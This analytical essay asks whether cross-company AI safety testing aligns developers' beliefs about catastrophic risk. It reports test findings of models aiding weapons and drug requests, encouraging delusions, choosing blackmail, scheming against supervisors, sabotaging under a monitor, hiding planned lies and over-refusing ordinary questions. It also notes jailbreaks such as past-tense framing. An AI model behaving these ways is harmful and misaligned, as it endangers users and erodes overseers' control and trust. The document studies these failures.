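# Whether Shared Safety Evaluation Brings Competing AI Developers to the Same View of Catastrophic Risk

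## Catastrophic risk, safety tests and what it means for beliefs to converge

Several companies competing to build the most capable AI models have begun to test one another's models for danger and share what they find. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, and members of an industry body now warn each other about weaknesses and threats. These exchanges give rivals some of the same facts. It is less clear whether they also lead rivals to the same view of how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, and the companies' leaders still disagreed publicly in September 2026.

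The question matters because a company that holds back loses the most when its rivals don't. Suppose the head of one company puts the chance of disaster at 10% and the head of a rival puts it at 1%. The first would give up six months for better safeguards if the second did the same, but the second would expect only a tenth of the benefit and consider the delay far too long. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which sets rules for handling dangerous models, Google warns that adopting certain safeguards would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". Agreement about the danger does not guarantee restraint, since two companies that both fear disaster may still race because each expects the other to. Agreement isn't strictly necessary either, because the threat of lawsuits can slow a company whose leaders see no danger. But a safety pact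 is hard to write and easy to leave when the companies' estimates of the risk differ tenfold.

### What the developers mean by a catastrophe

The four developers that matter most here are Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini; and Meta, which owns Facebook. Each has published a safety framework, a set of rules on which safeguards each dangerous capability requires. A threshold is the level of capability or risk at which the rules require action. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which lists twelve companies that have one.

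The frameworks largely agree that a disaster could come about in two ways. A person could misuse a model, for example to make a biological weapon or mount a large cyberattack, or people could lose control of the AI system itself. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer steer, change, confine or switch off an AI system that could do a lot in the real world, and have no practical way of regaining control. A common worry about loss of control is misalignment, meaning that a model pursues goals its makers did not intend.

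Definitions of catastrophic risk differ in how bad the outcome must be. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) set a very high threshold. California's SB 53 (2025), a law on the most powerful models, set a much lower one. OpenAI adopted nearly the same figures as SB 53 in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union.

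| Document | Harm that counts | Dangers covered |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Existential threats or fundamental destabilisation of global systems | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattack; AI that improves itself |
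| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident | Cyberattack; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
| Google | "Severe" harm, with no figure | The same weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment |
| Meta | Large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible effects | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattack; loss of control |

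An attack that killed sixty people would count as a catastrophe under OpenAI's legal document but fall far below the threshold in its *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI acknowledges that the two may define catastrophic risk differently. Two executives who put the risk at 5% and 0.5% may therefore not disagree, because they may be estimating the odds of different events, or of the same event by different dates. Here, catastrophic risk means the chance that AI causes mass death, irreversible loss of human control or damage on a comparable scale. This definition is close to the stricter ones in the table and has a much higher threshold than the Californian one.

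### Two kinds of test

A safety evaluation is a structured test of what dangerous things a model can do, or of what it tends to do when it has the chance. Tests of the first kind are called capability evaluations. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) borrows a definition from philosophy: a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". OpenAI's biological threshold, for example, depends on whether a model gives a novice (anyone with a basic technical background) meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat, beyond what tools available in 2021 offered. A tester can have some novices plan the work with the model and others without it, and compare the results.

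A propensity evaluation tests how a model tends to behave. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives the harmless example of asking a model whether it would prefer $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, or a 1% chance of $500. A model that takes the certain $10 shows aversion to risk, and may be just as good at arithmetic as one that gambles. A safety version might put an AI agent in a simulated office where a monitoring program interferes with its task, give the agent the ability to turn the program off, and count how often it does. Meta's scenarios for loss of control include a system that disables its monitors.

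The risk of misuse depends largely on a model's capabilities, because the human attacker supplies the intention, though the model's readiness to refuse also matters. The risk of losing control of a model depends on both its capabilities and its propensities. Google has a threshold for models with enough stealth and awareness of their surroundings that, without further safeguards, the company could not rule out that they could significantly undermine human control. Under Google's rules, a model above that threshold may still pose an acceptable risk if the company judges it very unlikely to have the propensities that would make it dangerous. Two companies could therefore agree about everything a model can do but disagree about how far to trust a test of its propensities.

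### Whose belief, and how anyone could tell

People who talk about what OpenAI or Meta believes may mean the views of the researchers who run the tests, the views of the chief executive, or the position set out in the company's safety framework. Test results pass mainly between researchers, but other people make the decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated member of staff, make the final determination on a risk assessment. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which the company's leadership can approve or reject. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk decides on deployment. Researchers at rival companies could therefore agree completely without changing what the companies do, if their shared view never reached the people who decide.

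The frameworks are poor evidence of how likely companies think a catastrophe is, even though they are public and in writing. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. (Anthropic has rewritten its policy since.) Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the maximum probability and severity of harm it will accept. A reader cannot infer a company's belief about likelihood from a document that contains no likelihoods. Stelling and colleagues add that the vague commitments also make it hard to predict what a company will decide.

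Thresholds can be a misleading guide to what a company believes. Suppose AI tools tripled the pace of AI progress for half a year. On the numbers alone, that would pass Anthropic's threshold for a dramatic acceleration, which is double the usual pace. It would miss OpenAI's threshold for its most serious level, which is a new generation of model in a fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024. The two companies would classify the same measurement differently without disagreeing about the facts. OpenAI also reports that it has treated models as over a threshold merely because it could not rule this out, so taking that classification as a belief would overstate the company's confidence.

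It helps to distinguish private beliefs, public statements and policies. A private belief is the probability a person would use if nobody were watching, a public statement is what the person tells others, and a policy is what the company does. Two invented companies, Alder and Birch, can illustrate the difference.

- Both chief executives privately put the risk at 10%. Alder's says so to a newspaper and delays a model. Birch's, with a share sale coming up, calls the risk manageable and releases on time. Only their beliefs match.
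- Both sign an open letter that calls the danger serious. Alder's chief executive thinks 10% and delays a model; Birch's thinks 1% and does not. Only their statements match.
- Both delay a model by three months. Alder's chief executive fears a disaster and says so. Birch's calls a disaster remote, sincerely, and delays because the lawyers are nervous. Only their policies match.

An observer who saw the letter alone, or the two delays alone, would report a meeting of minds that never took place.

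Anthropic's case shows that a developer's safety policy can change separately from its beliefs about risk. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, recounts that the company's original policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it declines to commit to the industry recommendations alone. It gives competition as the reason, arguing that if one developer stops while others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace. This explanation does not depend on the danger having shrunk. The company also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, including when its own contribution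 to the total is small because rivals' models are dangerous too.

SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, except for statements made reasonably and in good faith. This may discourage an executive who believes the risk is 10% from saying it is 1%, but it does not require the executive to disclose the 10% estimate.

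### Evidence, odds and distance

The usual way to work out how evidence should change a belief is Bayes' rule, and it is simplest in terms of odds. A probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9: one chance that the claim is true against nine that it is false. The probability a person gives the claim before seeing a piece of evidence is the prior, and the one afterwards is the posterior. The likelihood ratio states how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Then:

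posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose the claim is that AI will cause a catastrophe by some agreed date, and a worrying test result has a likelihood ratio of 3. An executive who starts at 10% has prior odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by 3 gives odds of 3 to 9, which is a probability of 25%. A rival who starts at 1% has prior odds of 1 to 99, which become 3 to 99, a probability of about 3%.

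The two executives have not moved closer together by either of two measures. The gap in percentage points has grown from 9 to about 22. The gap in log-odds, the difference between the natural logarithms of their odds, has stayed the same. The executives' log-odds were −2.20 and −4.60 before the test and are −1.10 and −3.50 after it. The gap is still 2.40 because multiplying both people's odds by 3 adds the same amount to both logarithms.

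Percentage points matter for policy because the harm a person expects, and so the sacrifice worth making to avoid it, rises in proportion to the probability. Log-odds show whether two people are responding to the evidence in the same way. But a comparison in percentage points can exaggerate agreement. If the test had been reassuring, with a likelihood ratio of one third, the executives' estimates would have dropped to about 3.6% and 0.3%. The gap would have fallen from 9 points to a little over 3, which would have looked like growing agreement, even though the gap in log-odds would not have changed.

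Convergence here means a lasting reduction in the gap between two parties' beliefs, as opposed to their statements or policies. Anyone who reports it has to say how they measured the gap. A gap that narrows in the week after an alarming result and then reopens does not qualify. Two companies can also converge on the same wrong estimate of risk.

### How two people end up at 10% and 1%

The same gap can have quite different causes, and they call for different remedies.

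The two executives may have different information. Suppose both began at 1%, and then the first company's private tests produced a result eleven times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Odds of 1 to 99 become 11 to 99, or a probability of 10%. The rival, who has not seen the result, remains at 1%.

Or they may have seen all the same evidence but have different priors. One thinks people have usually managed to control dangerous technologies and expects them to control AI too. The other thinks there is no useful precedent for a system more capable than its makers. Meta notes that experts still disagree widely about how AI capabilities will develop and how soon. As the calculation above shows, one more test result that both people interpret the same way does not change the gap between their log-odds.

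Finally, they may start from the same prior and see the same result but interpret it differently. Suppose an agent in a test switches off its monitor. One researcher takes this as a sign of what stronger systems will do outside tests and gives the result a likelihood ratio of 11. Another thinks the scenario encouraged the behaviour so strongly that a harmless model would have done the same, and gives it a ratio of 1, which leaves their estimate unchanged. They too end at 10% and 1%. Anthropic concedes in its policy that one party's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's".

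Sharing removes the first cause. When the company with the private result hands it over, a rival that has the same prior and interprets it the same way moves from 1% to 10%, and the gap closes. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, signed an agreement in March 2025 that addresses this kind of gap. According to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, it covers flaws that could compromise a model, threats from people seeking unauthorised access, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The list does not include members' own estimates of how likely a catastrophe is, or the reasoning behind them.

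## The exchanges between OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers

In June and early July 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety evaluations on the other company's models. They showed each other the results, then published them on 27 August. OpenAI called the exchange the first major exercise of its kind between AI developers.

Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which answer straight away, and o3 and o4-mini, reasoning models that work through a problem at length first. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which can do either. Each company also ran the tests on its own models for comparison. All six models were already public, and the testers used them through the API, which lets outside software send requests to a model. Both companies relaxed some of the filters outside the models that block dangerous requests, because these would have interfered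 with the tests. The results therefore describe the models themselves, and people using ChatGPT or the Claude app would have had more protection.

### What Anthropic found in OpenAI's models

Most of Anthropic's evidence came from conversations between AI models. In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) describe using a version of Claude Opus 4 without the usual training to refuse requests to play the user. It worked from 250 scenario descriptions, making up the user's messages and any files or computer systems the scenario needed. Each tested model went through about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. Claude Opus 4 then scored the transcripts, which did not identify the tested model unless it named itself. Bowman and colleagues warn that the scores mean little in absolute terms because they depend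 on a fairly arbitrary choice of scenarios. The paper relies only on clear differences between models.

The worst results concerned misuse. The testers gave GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 a system prompt, the deployer's standing instructions to a model, that encouraged them to comply. Both then helped simulated users shop for nuclear materials on the dark web, gave recipes for methamphetamine and improvised bombs, and advised on attacks on sporting events and dams. A direct request was usually enough, though sometimes it took several tries or a weak excuse, such as research. Claude Opus 4 did many of the same things, but less fully and after more elaborate pretexts. Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 were much more cautious. o3 was sometimes too cautious, wrongly refusing requests in about 4% of these extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4.

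Every model except o3 also showed some sycophancy, agreeing with users or praising them excessively. In the most serious cases, a model first urged a user with apparent delusions to seek help, then encouraged the delusions a few turns later. This was especially common with Opus 4 and GPT-4.1. Even o3 did something similar in one conversation where the system prompt stressed empathy. A simulated cancer patient suspected an oncologist of poisoning them, and o3 kept validating the story as it grew to include organised crime and witness protection.

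Overall, Bowman and colleagues judged o3 and o4-mini to be "aligned as well or better than our own models". The evidence is stronger for o3, since elsewhere they group o4-mini with the models that did worse on many measures. A Claude model grading its rivals might have been biased towards answers in Claude's style, which makes the good results for o3 more convincing than the bad ones for GPT-4o. But o3's advantage depended on the method. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 4 investigated each model 50 times for bad behaviour, with no scenarios to guide it, and o3 did no better than the Claude models.

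Anthropic had also built a few fictional scenarios around Claude's known weaknesses, in which a model could choose to blackmail someone or leak documents. GPT-4.1 behaved badly about as often as Anthropic's Sonnet models. The team had to alter the scenarios for the reasoning models, and in the altered version o3 chose blackmail in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%. Because of the changes, these rates are not comparable with Claude's. Bowman and colleagues think such results show only that all the models will do these things in some circumstances.

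One test made Anthropic's own models look more dangerous than OpenAI's. It gave a model an ordinary job and a harmful secret task while another AI watched for signs of sabotage. The Claude models succeeded at the secret task much more often, mostly because they were more competent in the test's set-up. That set-up did not keep the models' hidden reasoning from one turn to the next, which may have handicapped o3 and o4-mini. The main audit's set-up was also flawed. GPT-4o and o3 made mistakes in software tool commands in about 6% of conversations, almost certainly because Anthropic had designed the set-up for Claude.

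### What OpenAI found in Anthropic's models

OpenAI (2025) relied more on fixed sets of questions. One group of tests checked whether a model puts its standing instructions above a user's requests. In the simplest, the system prompt contains a password and the user tries to extract it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored perfectly. The Claude models also did slightly better than o3 when users pressed them over several turns to break their instructions. Human testers had discovered those lines of attack on OpenAI's models, which gave Claude an advantage.

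Claude scored below OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in a test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving forbidden answers. The test put each of 60 forbidden questions in about 20 disguises, and an automatic grader marked the replies. OpenAI's staff read a large selection of the errors and concluded that most of the gap came from the grader. In one case, a landlord who despised babies and disabled people asked how to hide these views from tenants while following anti-discrimination law. Opus 4 listed lawful ways to screen applicants and the landlord's legal duties, and the grader counted this as a successful jailbreak. Claude did prove vulnerable to harmful questions put in the past tense, as if the user were asking about history.

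Each company could read the results on hallucination, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact, in its own favour. Without web access, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions. On questions about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models but also made more errors. On a set of short factual questions, o3 and the Claude models had about the same ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Someone mainly worried about false information would prefer the Claude models' caution, but OpenAI pointed out that so many refusals make a model less useful.

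OpenAI also tested for scheming, meaning harmful action or deception in pursuit of a goal. It designed 13 scenarios with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, and ran each one 100 times. In one, an agent gets access to a powerful tool only after promising a supervisor not to use it, then finds that breaking the promise would produce a much better result. o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least. Opus 4 did worse with reasoning switched on than with it off, and o4-mini was similarly weak. OpenAI found "almost no difference between providers", even though the testers had developed most of the scenarios against OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. In some runs, models from both companies worked out that they were being tested, which may have changed their behaviour. When o3 planned to lie, it typically said so in its written reasoning, which would make it easier to monitor,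 whereas Opus 4 often planned to lie without saying so explicitly.

### What each company said it had learned

OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's tests supported its earlier findings about the strength of its reasoning models, and that the weaknesses the tests exposed generally matched its research priorities. It valued the more unusual scenarios, such as those on whistleblowing, and thought common testing software would make the exercise easier to repeat. Anthropic's researchers said the exchange had taught them about limitations in Claude and improved their own tests. They reported significant progress on misuse and moderate progress on sycophancy in the next model, Claude Opus 4.1, but did not credit OpenAI's findings for it. They expected joint exercises to remain a small part of their work, because these take a lot of organising and other developers can use tests that a company publishes.

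Neither company tried to estimate how likely real-world harm was or reported a changed view of catastrophic risk. The closest either came was Anthropic's comment that it was "not acutely concerned" about high-stakes sabotage or loss of control with any of the models, partly because the public had already been using them for some time. That comment covered only the models of mid-2025, and the risk of catastrophe depends mostly on later ones.

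The shared evaluation gave OpenAI and Anthropic more facts in common. Using different tests, both found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 easier to misuse than o3. Each also published results favorable to its competitor, which suggests that they reported their findings honestly.

How much those facts should have changed anyone's estimate of catastrophic risk depends on how surprising they were. Suppose a researcher at OpenAI put the risk at 10% and was already 95% sure that Anthropic would find o3 robust. By Bayes' rule, that result could raise the researcher's estimate to at most about 10.5% or lower it to no less than about 5%. It would fall to 5% only if the researcher believed the result had just a 50% chance of appearing in a world heading for catastrophe. Anthropic's researchers had less experience of o3, so the result could have surprised them more.

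Nobody published a probability of catastrophe from before or after the exercise, so there is no way to measure whether the teams' views shifted. Each team could easily have written down its estimate of the risk and how it expected the other's models to behave, then revised both after seeing the results. Without that record, the lack of reported changes isn't evidence that nobody changed their mind. Neither company described how its chief executive, Sam Altman at OpenAI or Dario Amodei at Anthropic, reacted.

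The findings also became simpler as they spread. In September 2026 the Indian newspaper Mint wrote that Anthropic's models had been more likely to deceive testers and OpenAI's more likely to help with harmful requests. In the original results, however, OpenAI found little difference in scheming between the two companies' models, and Anthropic found o3 more cautious than its own Opus 4.

### The Frontier Model Forum's private channel

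The Frontier Model Forum runs a permanent channel for this kind of information. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. All its members signed the voluntary agreement of March 2025. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* gives examples of the flaws, threats and capabilities the agreement covers, including jailbreaks, data poisoning (planting corrupt examples in the material a model learns from), signs that reveal an attacker, and a model's ability to help with weapons of mass destruction, attack computer systems or act autonomously.

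Of these kinds of information, news of a dangerous capability in a rival's model is the most likely to change someone's view of catastrophic risk, and it also has the least public documentation. In its *Progress Update* of February 2026, the Forum wrote that members had shared the information the agreement covers, and mentioned security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and better safety protocols. It gave no figures and no example of one company telling another about a dangerous capability. The Forum has also used the shared material to prepare guidance and test data on questions whose answers could help either a legitimate scientist or an attacker. It considers some of this too sensitive to publish. Only members receive the shared information, although the Forum planned to try including other AI companies.

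Members also use the channel to protect their business. Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to catch Chinese competitors who collect their models' answers to copy the models. The companies can cooperate on this without agreeing about catastrophic risk, since each loses money when someone copies its model.

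### The contract that OpenAI and Anthropic dropped

After the 2025 exercise, Wojciech Zaremba of OpenAI and Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic hoped to test future models together and to bring in other companies, according to Dataconomy. In September 2026, The Information first reported, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*, that the two companies had come close to a formal arrangement that year. The companies and their lawyers had discussed a binding contract earlier in the year, according to a digest of the story by Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news service. Each company would have had API access to the other's released models, but not to unreleased ones, and neither would have kept the other's data.

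News outlets disagreed about what happened next. Mint and *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) described the talks as ongoing. But *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) cited a summary by the podcast The AI Daily Brief, which said the companies reached the contract stage and then abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons". This version is more likely, because The Information's headline was in the past tense and its introduction suggested that a solution to OpenAI's safety problems "could lie in the recent past".

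Ehsan suggests that the companies feared lawsuits and the loss of trade secrets, but this is a guess. The deal's collapse is weak evidence about their views of the risk, because legal concerns can stop a contract even between companies that agree completely. By September both companies also supported embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with employee-like access. Even if signed, the contract would have given limited warning because it excluded unreleased models, so a rival could have found a danger only after the model's public release.

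### A planned standards body

The Next Web reported in *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* that Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, had each published a plan for regulating the most capable models. All three wanted independent outsiders to test models before release and a single body to set standards. They disagreed about how much power the US government should have.

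In September 2026 The Information reported, in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, that the three companies were planning a safety body without government oversight. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026) explains in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies modelled it on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The companies had wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the administration. Li Jia of Wallstreetcn adds that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, had publicly opposed new regulation.

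According to Li, the body would set rules for reporting safety incidents, certify auditors, support outside testing before release and spell out what the companies' voluntary promises require. The planners had not decided whether it should test models itself, which a US government centre already does in part. Reports conflict on how far the planners had got with hiring. ETV Bharat reported in *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) that they had already approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser, to be chief executive. Li lists him only as a candidate and notes that the planners had not yet contacted some of the people on the list. The companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and no report of a launch had appeared by early December.

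If the proposed body does launch, a common rule on which models need testing could end some disputes caused by different thresholds, even if companies still disagreed about how likely a catastrophe is. Meta would probably stay out of the first round of assessments, and Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards. The founders would be companies whose leaders had already called for such a body, so any later agreement among them might reflect who joined rather than what they learned from one another.

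### An agreed position on one danger

OpenAI and Anthropic have taken a joint public position on one specific danger. In a statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Both companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and agreed that there was no immediate threat to the public. They also agreed on the need to move quickly to post-quantum cryptography, a newer kind of encryption that rests on different mathematics. The two companies rarely issue joint statements, as Khaleej Times noted in *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026).

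Shared testing doesn't explain this agreement, because each company made its discoveries independently. The subject also leaves less room for dispute than the behaviour of an AI agent in a fictional office. Other experts can check whether a mathematical attack works, and a replacement for the weak encryption already exists. Nobody can yet check in the same way whether a future model would escape human control.

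The companies also shared an interest in the position they took. The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks* that the National Security Agency had called the discoveries a "significant threat". The agency had also reportedly asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. In their statement, the companies argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from finding the same weaknesses. Companies that wanted to continue would have reason to say this whatever they privately believed. Their plans for their own systems are better evidence that they take the danger seriously. Both had expected to move to the new encryption several years from now, and both now aim to finish in the first half of 2027.

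## What rivals disclose and what they hold back

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only those already released. Each company also has evidence of danger from its unreleased models and its own agents' mistakes, which a rival sees only if the company chooses to share it. A well-known argument in economics implies that the company usually will, because withholding the evidence would look worse than disclosing it.

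### Why silence should unravel

In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published an argument about a seller who knows how good a product is and can either prove it to buyers or say nothing, but cannot lie. Suppose that AI developers' safety results are spread evenly from 0 (very dangerous) to 100 (very safe), that customers and regulators value each developer at its score, and that publishing costs nothing. If people inferred nothing from silence, they would value a silent developer at the average, 50. Every developer above 50 would then do better to publish. The silent ones would now average 25, so everyone above 25 would publish too, and the average would fall to 12.5, then to about 6. This process, which economists call unravelling, ends when everyone has published except perhaps the developer at 0, which is valued the same either way.

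Now suppose that publishing is as bad for a developer as losing 20 points. If every developer below some score *t* stays silent, people value the silent ones at *t*/2. A developer at *t* does equally well by publishing, which leaves it with *t* − 20, or by staying silent, which gives it *t*/2, so *t* must be 40. Developers above 40 publish and those below do not. Outsiders can't tell a developer at 39 from one at 2, although they most need to know about the one at 2. The cut-off is always twice the loss from publishing, and once that loss reaches 50 points nobody publishes.

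Even when publishing is free, unravelling can also stop short if outsiders are unsure whether a company has anything to disclose, as Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). If only half of developers have run the test, and nobody can tell which half, those that have run it gain by hiding any score below about 41. Even if nine in ten have run it, those scoring below 24 gain by hiding their scores, because outsiders may take them for developers that haven't run the test.

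The argument also assumes that everyone agrees on which results are good. That assumption fits AI badly, because a high score on a test of automated research may please investors and alarm regulators. A developer that keeps quiet about such a test may have a weak model or one strong enough to alarm regulators.

### What disclosure costs an AI developer

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), sharing quickly loses its value if companies fear "regulatory penalty, competitive disadvantage, or legal liability". Each of these deters members from sharing, as the 20-point cost does.

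Disclosure can put a developer at a competitive disadvantage, partly by revealing trade secrets. An outsider who wants to judge whether a model's bad behaviour will get worse needs to know how the company trained it, and a rival could use the same details to build a better product. Rivals could also copy the model, because a thorough safety test produces thousands of long transcripts that are useful for training a competing model, especially if they include the tested model's private reasoning. The contract that OpenAI and Anthropic dropped in 2026 would have stopped either from keeping the other's data. The Forum's agreement limits recipients to nine uses, all connected with safety or security. But one of these uses is generating training data to fix known safety gaps, so the distinction between learning from a rival's evidence and training on it is not always clear.

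Liability gives companies a reason to avoid written records of danger. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over an incident in which agents running on its models set off a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general described the incident as one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". Courts often consider what a company knew and when, so a worrying test result could help a plaintiff, and sharing the result puts it in a rival's files too. The company may respond by sharing less or by not running the test at all, and outsiders can't tell which. Dye described this situation. The Forum warns that companies will also limit what they share if joining a private exchange triggers a duty to report to the government.

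Antitrust law, which forbids competitors to collude, is a further obstacle. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) examines how it might apply to joint safety work in the United States. The concerns include exchanges of commercially sensitive information and agreements that restrict output. Felstead argues that the possibility of a case can deter companies even if they would win it. In 2024, Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on what safety cooperation the law allows.

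The legal risk probably varies with what the companies share. A regulator would have little reason to object to two companies running the same test on their models. But if they agree to pause development when a model passes some threshold, they are, on the face of it, competitors agreeing to produce less. Telling a rival what would make you delay a release raises a similar concern. This could make it harder for exchange to align beliefs, because a company's plans for delay are better evidence of how seriously it takes a catastrophe than its test scores are. The Forum built its channel to satisfy antitrust law and protect intellectual property, and calls its scope "deliberately narrow".

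### Why a rival's warning counts for less

Unravelling applies to claims that a company can prove. Much of what one developer might tell another is opinion, such as a warning that a training method is dangerous and everyone should slow down. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed messages like this in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). Economists now use the term cheap talk for such messages, which nobody can check and which carry no direct penalty for the sender.

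Suppose Alder, one of the two invented companies, knows how dangerous a new training method is on a scale from 0 to 100, where every value is equally likely. Birch, the other company, doesn't know the value, but if it did, it would delay its next model by one day for each point. Alder wants Birch to delay ten days longer than that, because Alder wins customers during the delay. If Birch believed whatever figure it heard, Alder would add ten to the true one. Birch knows this, so Alder can't credibly report an exact figure.

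A cruder message can still work, in which Alder says "low" when the danger is below 30 and "high" when it is above. Birch then delays by the average for that range, which is 15 days for "low" and 65 for "high". Alder has no reason to lie, because it prefers the shorter delay when the danger is below 30 and the longer one when it is above. At exactly 30, it wants a delay of 40 days, which is equally far from 15 and 65. So Birch learns something, but much less than Alder knows. If Alder wanted 25 or more extra days, Birch would learn nothing from any message.

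In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports the appeal alongside Anthropic's own faster progress and its plans for what could be the largest share offering ever. A rival might accept that Amodei was sincere and still learn little about the danger from his appeal. Suppose an executive thinks Anthropic had a 90% chance of issuing such a warning if the danger was real and a 60% chance if it was not. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so the warning would raise the executive's estimate that the danger is real from 10% to about 14%.

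A developer's warning is harder to dismiss when the developer gives something up to make it, as when it reports a serious flaw in its own model or holds back a product it could have sold. A bluffing developer would rather avoid that sacrifice. When a rival can check the evidence by running the test again, it does not have to take the developer's word for it, which is the best argument for exchanging tests and transcripts instead of opinions.

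### Who decides what evaluators may publish

Embedded evaluators could overcome several of these obstacles. An outsider with access to a company's private evidence can confirm that the company ran its tests, and can report on the danger without giving rivals the details. How useful this is to anyone else depends on what the evaluator is allowed to publish.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". But Reuters reported, citing people familiar with the talks, that as late as 5 October both companies were privately seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, partly because they feared evaluators would carry secrets to competitors. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work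 and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Anthropic said the report did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

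Anthropic agreed on terms with METR on 15 October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing what Anthropic removed. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that the two sides agreed on the redaction categories in advance, and that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies.

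Few evaluators get these terms. Anthropic's newest partners receive limited information for narrow investigations and need approval to publish. They include SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons. Evaluators at an intermediate level see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

OpenAI signed agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro reports that, depending on the evaluation, these organisations can see unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the engineers responsible. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the evaluators can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. A delay could matter a good deal to a rival, which might need a warning before it trains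 its next model.

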